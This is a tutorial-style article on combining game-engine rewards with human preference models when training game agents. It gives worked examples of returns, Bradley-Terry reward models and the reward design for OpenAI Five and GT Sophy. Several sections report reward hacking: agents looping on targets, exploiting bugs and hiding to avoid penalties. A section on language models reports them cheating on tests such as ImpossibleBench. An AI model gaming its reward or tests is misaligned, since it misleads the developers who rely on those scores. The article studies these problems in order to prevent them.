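# Combining engine-derived rewards with human preferences in game agent training

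## What game engines measure, what people judge, and how each becomes a reward

A game agent is a program that plays a video, board or card game. Developers often train game agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that earn more reward. The game engine, the software that runs the game, already tracks points, deaths and completed objectives, so a program can read them with almost no extra work. A reward based on these measurements is an *engine reward*. People can also watch the agent play and judge which play is better. Their judgements are too few to steer training directly, so developers usually train a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict them. Its predictions serve as a *preference reward*. A *hybrid reward* is any training objective that uses both an engine reward and human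 judgements.

The agent that scores highest can be one that people don't want to play with. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game with bots. In the game, a person and a bot share an arena and catch moving targets, worth up to 15 points each, for a team score. One of the five bots, named Ignorant, planned the best route over up to three targets without information about which target the person was chasing. It scored higher than any other bot, whether the arena held at most five targets or fifteen, and with five its teams also had the best combined score. Yet people scored worst when paired with it, and it took more of the targets they were chasing than any other bot. Given a choice of two bots, they picked it only 20% of the time with five targets and 23% with fifteen. One player wrote that a different bot "felt less like competition and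 more like a fellow teammate".

The Ignorant bot was a hand-written planner, so it shows what maximising points leads to, but not that training leads to the same result. Siu, Peña and colleagues had earlier tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, they paired 29 people with two bots in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. One bot, Other-Play, had learned to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, while the other, SmartBot, followed hand-written rules. Team scores did not differ significantly, but players preferred SmartBot on almost every question. One participant scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, and still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. Another found the learned agent's play so stressful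 that it gave them a headache, according to a researcher in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the study.

Players sometimes like the AI partners that score well. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), the AI partner with the highest average score (476, against 370 and 356 for its two rivals) was also the favourite of 48 of the 66 players. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) repeated the Hanabi work with 241 people and eight types of bot in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, and some learned agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings. Across all the bots, though, the team's score correlated only weakly with those ratings, at 0.35, or 0.20 without a bot that moved at random. The score therefore accounted for only about 12% or 4% of the variation in ratings, so a developer who looks only at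 the score can't predict well whether players will like an agent.

Mayer and colleagues' experiment also shows a drawback of dropping the score and training only on what people like. With five targets, the most popular bot was Bottom-Feeder, which players chose 67% of the time. It went after the least valuable targets and left the good ones to the person, and its teams scored less than the Ignorant bot's. An agent trained on those choices alone might well learn to play badly. Another bot, Omit, suggests that the conflict is partly avoidable. It planned like Ignorant but kept off the person's targets, and it came close to Ignorant's team score while players chose it in 65% of its pairings.

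The other obstacle is getting enough human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone can afford to have people grade. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each pair. This took between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment and covered less than 1% of what the agent did, so a network had to predict human judgements for the rest.

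### Policy, return and advantage

As a hypothetical example, a companion bot fights beside a human player in a cooperative shooter. It earns 1 engine point for each hit on an enemy, and human raters score each match from −1 to +1 for teamwork.

The bot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. In modern systems the rule is usually a neural network that takes the bot's observations and outputs a probability for each available action. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to finish, here a match. At every step the bot receives a *reward*. If it learns from the engine alone, the reward is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. Training tries to increase the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Usually the sum is discounted, so a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The tutorial that opens with OpenAI's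 *Part 1* gives an everyday reason for discounting, that cash now is better than cash later, and a mathematical one, that an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite value.

Suppose three steps of a match remain and γ is 0.9. If the bot shoots right away, it hits on the first step, misses on the second and hits on the third. If it moves to shield a wounded teammate instead, it only has time for one hit, on the third step.

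- Shoot: 1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 1) = 1.81
- Shield: 0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 1) = 0.81

If the current policy picks each action half the time, its average return from this position is 1.31. The *advantage* of an action is the return it leads to minus that average, so shooting has an advantage of +0.50 and shielding has −0.50. Neither value accounts for the teammate. The sign of the advantage determines the direction of the learning update and its magnitude determines the size, so shooting becomes more likely and shielding less likely. After enough updates, the bot will hardly ever shield anyone.

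Now suppose the raters' score is the only reward, and they give the match −0.5 if the bot shoots and +0.8 if it shields. The average is 0.15. If we ignore the discount over so few steps, the advantages are −0.65 for shooting and +0.65 for shielding, so the same update now makes shielding more likely instead of shooting. This result depends on the two matches being identical up to that moment. In practice, one rating arrives after thousands of actions, most of which didn't affect it, and the learning algorithm has to average over many matches to estimate any one action's contribution.

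### Reading a reward from the engine

When a game engine keeps a usable count, connecting it to a training run takes very little work. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game agents, adds a small piece of code to each game that passes internal state such as score, level, coordinates, lives, coins and checkpoints directly to the evaluator, which therefore doesn't have to infer them from the screen. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), an AI coding agent read the source code for 395 training games to find the variable that holds the score in each, and one inserted line per game exposed that variable. The reward can be the change in the score from one moment to the next.

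Not every game has a usable score. The same project accepted a score only if the game itself maintains it and it rises with performance, changes often, depends on the player and does not increase by itself. The coding agent judged 853 games eligible, rejected 290 and found no score in another 923. *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026) describes a different difficulty with commercial games, where a developer without access to the engine must extract values from the computer's memory or rebuild the game.

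An agent can also learn very little from a score that is easy to read. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses Montezuma's Revenge as its running example. Points in this Atari game are so rare that an agent can explore for a long time without receiving any. Developers are then tempted to add smaller rewards along the way, and each needs a weight. *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* uses chess to illustrate the risk of choosing a weight badly. If the value of a pawn is set too high, the agent may collect pawns but remain unable to win the game.

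### Turning comparisons into a reward

People find it hard to put a number on two seconds of play. Asking which of two clips is better is often easier, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on that question. To get from choices back to numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the two strengths together. If each strength is the exponential of a score R, the formula becomes

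P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. For a clip of play, R is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for each step. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. The sum has no discount, which assumes that a rater does not care when in the clip something good happens, but this seems harmless over two seconds.

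Suppose a rater prefers clip A, in which the companion bot shields a wounded teammate and lands one hit, to clip B, in which the bot runs ahead and lands four. Early in training, the reward model happens to give A a total of 0.4 and B a total of 1.4. The difference is −1, so the model predicts a 27% chance that a rater prefers A.

The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly the model predicted the rater's choice. For a clear choice, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the rater chose, which here is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If that probability had been 90%, the loss would have been only 0.11. Training changes the network to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss is −0.73 with respect to A's total and +0.73 with respect to B's (the size is one minus the probability given to the rater's choice), so the update raises A's total and lowers B's by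 equal amounts. If it moved each total by the full 0.73, A's would be 1.13 and B's 0.67, the predicted chance of A would rise to 61%, and the loss would fall to 0.49. The next update on the same pair would be smaller because the prediction would be less wrong.

A real update changes the network's weights instead of the two totals, and those same weights score every other clip. Scores for other scenes of shielding will probably rise too, including scenes no rater saw. This generalisation allows a few hundred comparisons to provide rewards throughout a whole training run, but when it is mistaken, the error becomes part of the reward.

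Raters sometimes have no clear preference or make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues let them call two clips equal, in which case the loss pulls the two totals together, or incomparable, in which case the pair is discarded. They also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. The plain formula gives a mistake almost no probability when the two totals are far apart, so a single careless click can produce a large correction. With a gap of 6, the loss for a wrong answer is about 6.0 under the plain formula and about 3.0 with the allowance for random answers.

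The formula depends only on differences between clips' total rewards, so adding the same constant to every total leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. This matters when a preference reward is added to an engine reward. An engine reward has a natural zero, since no hit means no point, but a preference reward does not, and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot supply one. The missing zero becomes a problem when matches vary in length, because a small bonus on every step makes long matches more valuable than short ones and so rewards a bot for dragging out a match. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the predictions to an average of zero and a constant spread, which is a sensible convention but not one that the raters' comparisons determine.

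The companion bot's raters give scores rather than comparisons. A developer can train a network to predict the scores directly, or can convert any two scores into a comparison, which discards how far apart they were.

### Gameability and coverage

How far a developer can trust a reward depends on its gameability and coverage. *Gameability* is how easily an agent can raise the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Raising it this way is called *reward hacking*. *Coverage* is the share of what designers or players care about that affects the reward. The companion bot's point per hit is gameable if, say, a harmless enemy keeps reappearing in one corner of the map, because the bot can stay there and collect points. Even without such an enemy, the reward has poor coverage because the bot earns nothing for shielding, sharing ammunition or waiting at a door.

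A win in chess is hard to fake, but it doesn't show whether the opponent enjoyed the game. That omission matters commercially. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) observes that unbeatable opponents spoil the fun, and that the industry puts player experience ahead of optimal play. A reward model, by contrast, can respond to almost anything a rater noticed, but it makes errors, and training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, including behavior the model overrates by mistake.

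Mayer and colleagues came close to measuring coverage. They first fitted a Bradley-Terry model to players' choices between bots using quantities the game could record: the two scores, the gap between them, the number of targets the bot took from the person, and how often their paths crossed. This model predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used the players' questionnaire answers instead, it predicted 84% with five targets and 81% with fifteen. Some of that improvement is to be expected, since calling a bot fun to play with is close to saying you would choose it. Still, the recorded quantities clearly missed most of what determined the players' choices.

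| | Engine signal | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per reading, once someone has connected it | Seconds of a person's time per short clip, more for a match |
| Frequency | Up to every step, though some games pay out rarely | Under 1% of the agent's interactions in Christiano and colleagues' experiments |
| Noise | None in the reading itself | Slips and disagreements between raters |
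| Gameability | Often high, depending on what it counts | Lower while people are watching; higher once a reward model stands in for them |
| Coverage | Only the events that someone chose to count | Broad, but limited to what a rater can see and notices |

The engine's side of the last row could be improved. In Mayer and colleagues' experiment, the scores themselves had no notable effect on which bot people chose, but two other recorded quantities did. People were less likely to choose a bot if its score was far from their own or, when targets were scarce, if it took their targets. In Hanabi, Siu and colleagues estimated in their 2025 study that a bot's teamwork rating fell by 9 points on a 35-point scale for each extra percentage point of moves in which it discarded a card it should have known it could play. The estimate is shaky because, apart from the random player, the bots differed by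 only about half a percentage point on this measure. But any engine could count such moves, and a developer could subtract them from the reward. Each added count needs a weight and gives the agent one more number to exploit.

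## Choosing engine signals and finding how they can be exploited

Before rewarding anything the engine counts, a developer should work out how an agent could collect the reward without playing well. That depends mostly on how the signal produces reward, so it helps to group candidate signals that way.

| Type of signal | Examples | How often it pays | Can the agent collect it repeatedly? | What it leaves out |
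|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Win, loss, finishing place | Once per episode | No | How the agent played |
| Objective event | Checkpoint, captured flag, destroyed tower | A few times per episode | Only if the objective resets | What happens between objectives, and what they cost |
| Accumulating counter | Points, gold, kills | Often, sometimes every few seconds | Usually, with no limit | Whether the total helps to win |
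| Penalty | Death, damage taken, illegal move | Whenever something goes wrong | Yes, but the agent gains by avoiding it | Good play that the agent never attempts |
| Raw telemetry | Position, speed, health, button presses | Every step | Yes | Whether a high value is good or bad |

Final outcomes are the hardest signals to exploit, but they can be too rare to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fighting games in which agents received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Standard algorithms could not learn to play well from these rewards. The solution was to reward a weighted sum of damage dealt and damage taken, plus a bonus for winning. The weights also set how aggressive the agent becomes, so a developer who adds such counters to the reward to speed up learning also chooses a style of play.

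The same event can fall under different types depending on the code. A checkpoint that gives a reward only on the first crossing is an objective event, but one that gives a reward on every crossing is a counter, and the agent can drive back and forth over it to collect more. Similarly, if a health reward adds every gain and subtracts every loss, getting hurt and healing cancel out, but if it only adds the gains, the agent can increase its reward by getting hurt and healing.

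### Documented exploits

The best-known exploit of a counter comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI included the game in a benchmark for racing agents, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to a goal, which can change the best policy unless it is potential-based.

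*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports two exploits of the Atari game Q\*bert that came from a different training method, an evolution strategy. The program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, played the game with each, ranked them by score alone, and averaged the top 50 into the next network, with more weight on the higher scorers.

One resulting agent stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill earned it a new one, so it could repeat the trick. This loop worked only because each episode continued through several lives, which was meant to let agents learn longer strategies.

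The other exploit relied on a bug. The agent completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, and the game awarded close to a million points before time ran out, without moving on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test runs, so its average of 263,242 points is far from both its high and its low scores. A developer could have found the extra-life loop by reading the rules, but probably could not have found the bug that way.

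Penalties tend to fail differently, by teaching the agent to avoid anything that risks incurring them. In *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, Mukherji, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for a combat game on a small grid, where a side wins by capturing the enemy base or eliminating the enemy. The reward for winning was 250, and the penalty for getting shot was initially 400. The agent learned to hide behind mountains instead of trying to win. When the researchers halved the penalty, its play became more balanced.

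A rough calculation shows why that could be enough. Suppose an attack ends either in a win or in the agent getting shot, and hiding earns nothing. Attacking is then better than hiding only if the chance of winning is above 400/650, or 62%. With a penalty of 200, the threshold drops to 200/450, or 44%. The real game had other rewards, including one for shooting an opponent, so the actual thresholds were different.

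Mukherji and colleagues also penalized the agent for trying to fire after it ran out of ammunition. When the penalty was high, the agent stopped shooting altogether, so they set it at 10. The seven numbers the agent observed did not include its remaining ammunition. It probably couldn't tell whether its gun was loaded, so never firing was the safe way to avoid the penalty.

A reward for staying alive can have the same effect as a penalty for dying. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in Riverraid, an Atari flying game, for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they survived without flying.

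### The reward behind OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, learned from a much larger set of hand-weighted signals. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other side's main building, the Ancient. The agent could act 7.5 times a second, or more than 13,000 times in half an hour, so a win alone gives little indication of which actions helped. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the full list of rewards. These are the main ones:

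| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Damage to the Ancient | 5 for its full health | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero |
| Change in health | 2 for full health | The hero |
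| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | The hero |

The −0.6 for a kill offsets part of the reward for the large amount of gold and experience that a kill also brings, and the total remains positive. Anyone auditing a reward has to add up everything that one event triggers, because a single entry can look like a mistake on its own.

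Each point of health is worth more when a hero has less left. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a health score of (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, which the table multiplies by 2. Losing the first quarter of its health lowers a hero's weighted score by about 0.25, while losing the last quarter lowers it by about 0.93. The agent therefore has much more reason to be careful when it is close to death.

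Heroes become far stronger during a match, so late events would otherwise dominate training. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the time in minutes. The win bonus is worth about 830 gold at the start and about 3,900 gold after half an hour, when the factor is 0.216.

OpenAI also made the reward *zero-sum* by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. If one team averages 2 points and the other 1.5, the averages become +0.5 and −0.5. dfarhi's July 2018 description of the design, *Dota Reward Function*, gives two reasons for this. The subtraction prevents the teams from finding situations where both profit, such as a truce in which everyone collects gold. It also rewards defence automatically, because saving a tower denies the enemy the reward for destroying it.

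A further adjustment, *team spirit*, shares rewards among teammates. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ runs from 0, when heroes keep what they earn, to 1, when they share everything equally. Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. At τ = 0.2, the hero receives 4.2 and each teammate 0.2. At τ = 0.97, the hero receives 1.12 and each teammate 0.97. dfarhi reports raising τ from 0.2 to 0.97 during training. Low values make it easier for a hero to learn what its own actions achieve, and high values encourage it to act for the team.

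OpenAI based the design loosely on potential-based shaping, without its guarantee, so nothing in the table prevents an agent from preferring gold to victory. Self-play probably prevented this, because OpenAI Five trained mainly against copies of itself, and a team that only collects gold will lose to one that spends it on an attack.

The extra reward terms mainly made training faster. In a small experiment, OpenAI trained an agent on wins and losses alone. The agent reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written bot about 105, and the version that beat the champions 254. It needed much more experience than an agent with the full reward and seemed weaker early in a match, but it consistently beat the hand-written bot. A developer with enough computing power may need fewer hand-set weights than the Dota table suggests.

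### Whether capable agents exploit rewards more

Pan and colleagues tested whether a flawed reward is more dangerous when the agent is more capable. They built nine *proxy rewards*, measurable substitutes for a true reward, in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, while others measured a goal by the wrong quantity or in only part of the environment. They trained agents of very different sizes on each proxy, then checked how the agents scored on the true reward.

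The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

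A proxy that usually agrees with the true reward can still be unsafe. The two were positively correlated in most of the cases, including some where the agents exploited the proxy, and negatively correlated only in the traffic example.

For games, the evidence on network size is weaker than the headline finding suggests. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward under either proxy. Under the reward for surviving without shooting, agents with larger networks flew better, stayed alive longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints. However, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying, further training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent choose its actions more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy stayed about the same.

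Most newer evidence comes from language models. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that exploitation gets worse as models become more capable, but experimental results are mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its reward 8% of the time, compared with 45% to 50% for three models with 7 to 8 billion. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited their rewards less, though the largest still did so 11.9% of the time with the better of two reward designs. Size is clearly not the only factor, since *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to exploit a reward within 100 training steps, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, never did.

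Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as an exploit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of individual features and used hidden tests that combined them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, but it never disappeared. A weak model may fail the hidden tests simply because it can't make the features work together, though. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem with tests that contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on these tests, and GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

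Comparisons between finished models also mix up the effects of capability and training, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, trained from the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Most of the five language models tested in the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also cheated more as the games got harder.

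These results may arise because a more capable agent can reach both the intended solution and the exploit more easily, so the outcome depends on which one it finds first and which gives more reward. A developer can't assume that a larger agent will be either safer or worse. Any change to the network's size, the length of training or the available actions is a reason to look for exploits again.

### Estimating what an exploit could earn

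Before training, a developer can roughly quantify how exploitable each signal is by estimating the most reward an agent could earn from it without ever meeting the goal.

1. Write down the goal as something that the engine or a person can check after a match, and keep it separate from the reward.
2. For each signal, multiply its weight by the most times an agent could trigger it in one episode without meeting the goal. If a target reappears, assume that the agent hits it every time. In an endless game with discount factor γ, a reward r collected now and every k steps afterwards is worth r/(1 − γ^k).
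3. Add up all the rewards that a single event triggers.
4. Work out what the agent earns by hiding, standing still or prolonging the match.
5. Compare these totals with the return from a good honest match. If an exploit comes close, limit the signal, pay it only once or remove it, and then repeat the calculation.

Simple arithmetic can reveal how a reward could be exploited. The strategy-game environment *Gym-μRTS* (2021) gives 10 points for a win, 4 for each combat unit produced, and 1 for each resource harvested or valid attack begun. Producing three combat units therefore earns more than winning, and an attack earns its point even if it does no damage. The developers recognised that agents could earn more from other useful actions than from winning, and they tracked wins and losses separately. They avoided a much larger bonus for winning because very large rewards seemed to make learning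 worse.

A large bonus for winning would not necessarily help anyway. Suppose the companion bot from the earlier example, which earns one point per hit, plays a ten-minute match in which a harmless enemy reappears every five seconds. Hitting that enemy each time it reappears earns 120 points, while playing normally earns 40. A bonus of 100 for winning raises the total for normal play to 140, but a bot that hits the harmless enemy for eight minutes and then helps to win in the last two could earn 96 + 8 + 100 = 204. Rewarding only the first hit on that enemy would limit the loop to one point.

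The next step is to write a simple exploiting bot and a simple honest one, and run both. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) did this for a cleaning game before training any agent. One bot hid dirt by standing on it, while the other carried it to a bin. Over 20 layouts, the exploiter's true reward averaged 0.0 and the honest bot's averaged 3.6, but their proxy rewards averaged 24.0 and 23.9, so the proxy gave an agent no reason to prefer cleaning.

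Neither the arithmetic nor a scripted bot will find a bug that nobody knows about, like the one in Q\*bert. To find one, the developer has to watch the highest-scoring episodes during training, especially when a few scores are far above the rest.

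## Writing human standards as engine-measured penalties

A developer can train an agent towards a human standard without training a reward model on people's judgements. The developer works out which events break the standard, finds them in the data that the engine already records, and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever one happens. The agent then trains on an engine reward alone, and people's views affect training only through whoever writes the reward formula.

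Car racing is a hard test of this approach because drivers have to be fair as well as fast, and an engine measures speed much better than fairness. Sony AI faced this problem when training GT Sophy, an agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. In 2021, GT Sophy raced twice against a team of four top players, and referees could penalise it for dirty driving.

### The Gran Turismo reward

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) built the reward as a weighted sum of terms and tuned the weights by hand. The agent, GT Sophy, acted ten times a second. In the table, Δ means the change since the previous action.

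| Term | Value at each step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Δ(distance along the centre line), or 0 while off the course |
| Leaving the track | −Δ(time off the course) × speed² |
| Wall contact | −Δ(time touching a wall) × speed² |
| Tyre slip | −(slip ratio, at most 1) × (slip angle), summed over four tyres |
| Passing | −Δ(distance to opponent), summed over opponents up to 40 m ahead or 20 m behind |
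| Any collision | −1 on contact with another car |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² on hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting collision (one track only) | −1 for rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, or for a collision in a curve unless an opponent hit the agent from behind |

In the passing term, distance is positive when the opponent is ahead, so the agent is rewarded for closing the gap and penalized equally for losing the same ground. It therefore can't gain reward by repeatedly passing the same car. The team added this term because rewarding progress alone taught the agent to follow a fast opponent safely instead of trying to overtake. The penalty for leaving the track keeps the agent from cutting corners. The penalty for touching walls keeps it from using them to change direction quickly, as Vasco, Seno and colleagues explain in *A Super-human Vision-based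 Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024).

The 2022 reward had no steering term. Vasco and colleagues added two for a later agent that sees the track through a camera. One subtracts the size of each change in steering angle, |θ_t − θ_(t−1)|. The other applies when two consecutive changes go in opposite directions and both exceed a threshold. It subtracts

1 / (1 + exp(−c(D − D₀)))

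where D is the combined size of the two changes, D₀ is the size at which the penalty reaches half its maximum, and c sets how sharply it rises.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical weights for a similar reward, but its track and wall penalties grow with speed rather than speed squared. D₀ is about 2 degrees, so jerking the wheel one degree left and one degree right incurs half the maximum penalty. The weights are 1 for progress, 3 for passing, 10 for leaving the track and 20 for wall contact. The penalty for a collision is a fixed 6 points plus 0.5 times the squared difference in speed.

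If these quantities are in metres and seconds, time off the course multiplied by speed is the distance driven there. Each metre off the track then cancels ten metres of progress, and each metre along a wall cancels twenty. Gentle contact carries a much smaller penalty. A touch that lasts one step, at a speed difference of 2 metres per second, loses 6 + 0.5 × 2² = 8 points, while gaining 3 metres on a nearby opponent earns 9. A nudge could therefore increase the agent's total reward if it won ground that the agent couldn't gain cleanly. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the penalty is 56 points, and the agent would have to gain almost 19 metres to offset it.

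### Why sportsmanship was hard to specify

In racing, human referees called stewards review each incident and decide which driver, if any, deserves a penalty. In Gran Turismo, a penalty forces the car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. Small accidental touches are common and acceptable. Beyond that the rules are ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affected the cars moments later. The engine gave GT Sophy only a flag that two cars had touched. It did not record who caused the contact or whether it deserved a penalty.

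Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to close this gap. The first agents received a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it. Some braked around opponents or gave way when one approached. With a very large penalty, the agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame, but had too few labelled collisions. Instead they wrote rules by hand, based on the examples they had and on conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agents found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. Just over a week before the first match, these agents shoved cars aside and blocked aggressively in a test against racers from Polyphony Digital, the game's developer.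 The feedback was that stewards would disqualify them in the real event.

In the remaining week, the team went back to penalising every collision, but only lightly, and added heavier penalties for rear-end and unsporting collisions. The light penalty closed the loopholes because every contact now carried a penalty. The heavier penalties covered only clearer cases of bad driving, so the agent had less reason to avoid every car near it. By then the agent also drove better in traffic and had trained against better opponents, so the light penalty did not make it timid again.

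The main change to the reward came before the July match, which GT Sophy lost 86–70. Its cars received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human team received one penalty. Wurman and colleagues made only "small modifications" to the rewards before the October rematch, which GT Sophy won 104–52. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes the improvement to other changes. The team replaced two separate policies with a single larger network, added practice at catching cars 30 to 70 metres ahead, trained against stronger opponents and tested for timid braking. GT Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact on the Sarthe circuit alone, so there is no sign that cleaner driving explains the win.

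The collision terms affected behaviour. Wurman and colleagues trained versions of the October agent without some or all of them, and these versions had questionable collisions more often. Test drivers and stewards judged these agents much too unsportsmanlike.

But agents trained with the same penalties behaved differently depending on their training opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in cars later caused many collisions. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. A penalty that ignores fault makes this likely, because the expected penalty for driving close to another car depends on how often that car causes a crash.

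People also had a large say in choosing agents after training. The team saved thousands of policies and filtered them by lap times, collisions and other measurements. A committee then reviewed the rankings, plots and videos, and test drivers raced the finalists and gave impressions that counted in the final choice. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team tried many variations of the reward until the test drivers found the agent acceptable. In October, GT Sophy used the resulting policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a more competitive one. The team relied on human judgements to write GT Sophy's reward and to decide which agents could race, though the reward itself contained none.

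### Penalising blocking without contact

A collision flag also misses unfair driving in which the cars don't touch. In *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025) wrote two racing rules as tests on the positions of two cars over time. They count a car as blocking if it is ahead and the cars' sideways positions differ by no more than one car's width. The one-motion rule allows a defender a single sideways move to block. Their program reports a violation if the defender goes from not blocking to blocking, stops blocking, and then blocks again. The enough-space rule protects a faster attacker who is within a car's width of the track edge. A defender that isn't blocking at that moment breaks the rule if it blocks later.

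These tests capture behaviour that the Gran Turismo terms leave out, but the one-motion test still can't identify fault. It uses only the cars' relative positions, so if an attacker weaves from side to side behind a defender who is driving straight, the same four moments occur and the test counts a violation by the defender. The tests also need a stretch of driving rather than a single step, so Huang and colleagues applied them to whole planned trajectories in a simulated race instead of using them as rewards for each step of training.

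### Generating the reward automatically

Sony's experts needed years of trial and error to arrive at their reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, gave most of that work to language models, using the newer Gran Turismo 7. Their only description of the goal was "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round had five steps:

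1. GPT-4o read the goal and a description of the variables that the game exposes, then wrote ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler terms.
2. A filter kept the five that agreed best with preferences from earlier rounds.
3. The researchers trained one agent on each of the five, for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. GPT-4.1 compared every pair of agents, using video and data from the game, and a Bradley-Terry model turned its ten choices into a ranking.
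5. One of the researchers described the best agent's behaviour in writing, and GPT-4o used those comments in the next round.

After four rounds, the researchers trained new agents on the final reward for the full training time. They used preferences only to choose among engine rewards, so the agents still trained on code that a developer can read.

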